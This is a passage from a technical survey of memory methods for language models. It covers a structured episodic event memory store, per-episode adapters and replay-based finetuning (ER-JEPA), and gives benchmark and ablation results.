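Some systems from 2026 replace the oracle with a working memory store. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Episodic Event Memory*, built one for assistants that need to remember long conversations. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. A language model reads each passage and writes a summary with a record of each event in it. The record has slots for participants, action, time, location, reason and method.
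2. If a new record describes the same event as an earlier one, the model merges them. The merged record points to all the passages it came from.
3. A separate store holds facts as subject, relation, object and time, also with pointers to their passages.
4. When a question arrives, the system uses the facts to find the most relevant passages. It then looks up the event records for those passages and adds other passages that the records point to.
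5. The model answers with the passages, event records and facts in its prompt.

In one conversation, Joanna asks Nate how long he has had "them", and he answers three years. The resulting record covers both the question and the answer. Because the conversation took place in January 2022, the record also includes an approximate date when Nate got them, January 2019, which neither of them mentioned.

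Applied to Mira's story, the method might produce this record:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Participants | Mira, the bus driver |
| Action | Mira travelled to Copperton |
| Time | Arrived at dawn |
| Location | Andoria |
| Reason | To get a stamp from the ministry |
| Method | By bus, with a ticket she bought after selling a goat |

The system would put "Copperton is the capital" in its store of facts. The record keeps what happened and drops how the story tells it, which is almost the reverse of teaching a fact through a story.

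Lu and colleagues tested the system on two sets of questions about long conversations, using an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They compared it with a search for similar passages (NV-Embed-v2) and with HippoRAG 2, a memory system that links passages in a graph. The scores are percentages of answers that another language model judged correct:

| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Similar passages | 74.7 | 58.4 |
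| HippoRAG 2 | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Event records and facts | 78.0 | 65.0 |

Removing the event records lowered the LoCoMo score to 75.0, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. The records therefore contribute, but the gain over a simpler search is only a few points. On LongMemEval, the system's largest gain over HippoRAG 2 was on questions about information that had changed during the conversations, where it scored 70.5 per cent against 56.4, though the search for similar passages reached 65.4. It did worse than HippoRAG 2 on questions that combined several sessions, at 54.9 per cent against 58.7, although the merged records are meant to gather scattered evidence.

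The gap between the event memory and an oracle was much larger. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 69.3 per cent of the LoCoMo questions and 68.6 per cent of the LongMemEval questions when it received only the relevant context, compared with 56.1 and 60.8 per cent when it used the event memory.

Writing and merging the records also takes many calls to a language model, and a mistake made then can stay in the store permanently. The fixed slots may not suit more abstract information. The model never trains on the conversations, so the results are not evidence of whether event narratives make good training text.

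A system could instead store each episode in its own weights. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which each episode had its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, and a gate switched on the adapter most relevant to a cue. Learning one episode is then less likely to damage the memory of another. But the gate still has to choose the right episode, and the weights each episode needs limit how many the system can store.

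### Replaying examples during finetuning

A memory can also help during training and then disappear. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, took this approach with a finetuning method called LLM-JEPA. That method trains on pairs such as a description and the computer code that matches it. As well as predicting the code, the model learns to predict the internal representation of the code from that of the description. ER-JEPA stores past pairs and brings some back at each step, so that the loss becomes:

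L = L(new examples) + β × L(replayed examples)

Here β sets the weight of replay. The researchers delete the store after training, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run and retrieves nothing when it answers.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B learned to turn descriptions into regular expressions, which are formulas for matching patterns in text. With equal computation, accuracy rose from 68.75 per cent with LLM-JEPA to 83.65 per cent with replay of similar examples. An important control applied the extra loss to examples the model was already training on at that step, without bringing back any from the past:

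| Finetuning method | Exactly correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.6 |
| LLM-JEPA | 68.8 |
| With extra loss on current examples | 81.2 |
| With replay of similar past examples | 83.7 |
| With replay of the worst-aligned past examples | 83.4 |
| With replay of random past examples | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement over LLM-JEPA therefore came without any memory of earlier examples. Adding the memory contributed only 2.2 to 3.8 points. Choosing examples at random worked slightly better than choosing them by their similarity to the current ones. In another test, increasing the store from 10 examples to 10,000 raised accuracy only from 84.2 to 85.0 per cent, and the larger stores used more computation.

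Pu and colleagues also report gains beyond regular expressions, in mathematics, database queries and general knowledge questions. But the "episodes" their method replays are pairs of inputs and answers, such as a description and its formula. If a developer finetuned a model on stories about Andoria, replay might help the model retain them, but it might also help a model retain a list of plain statements.
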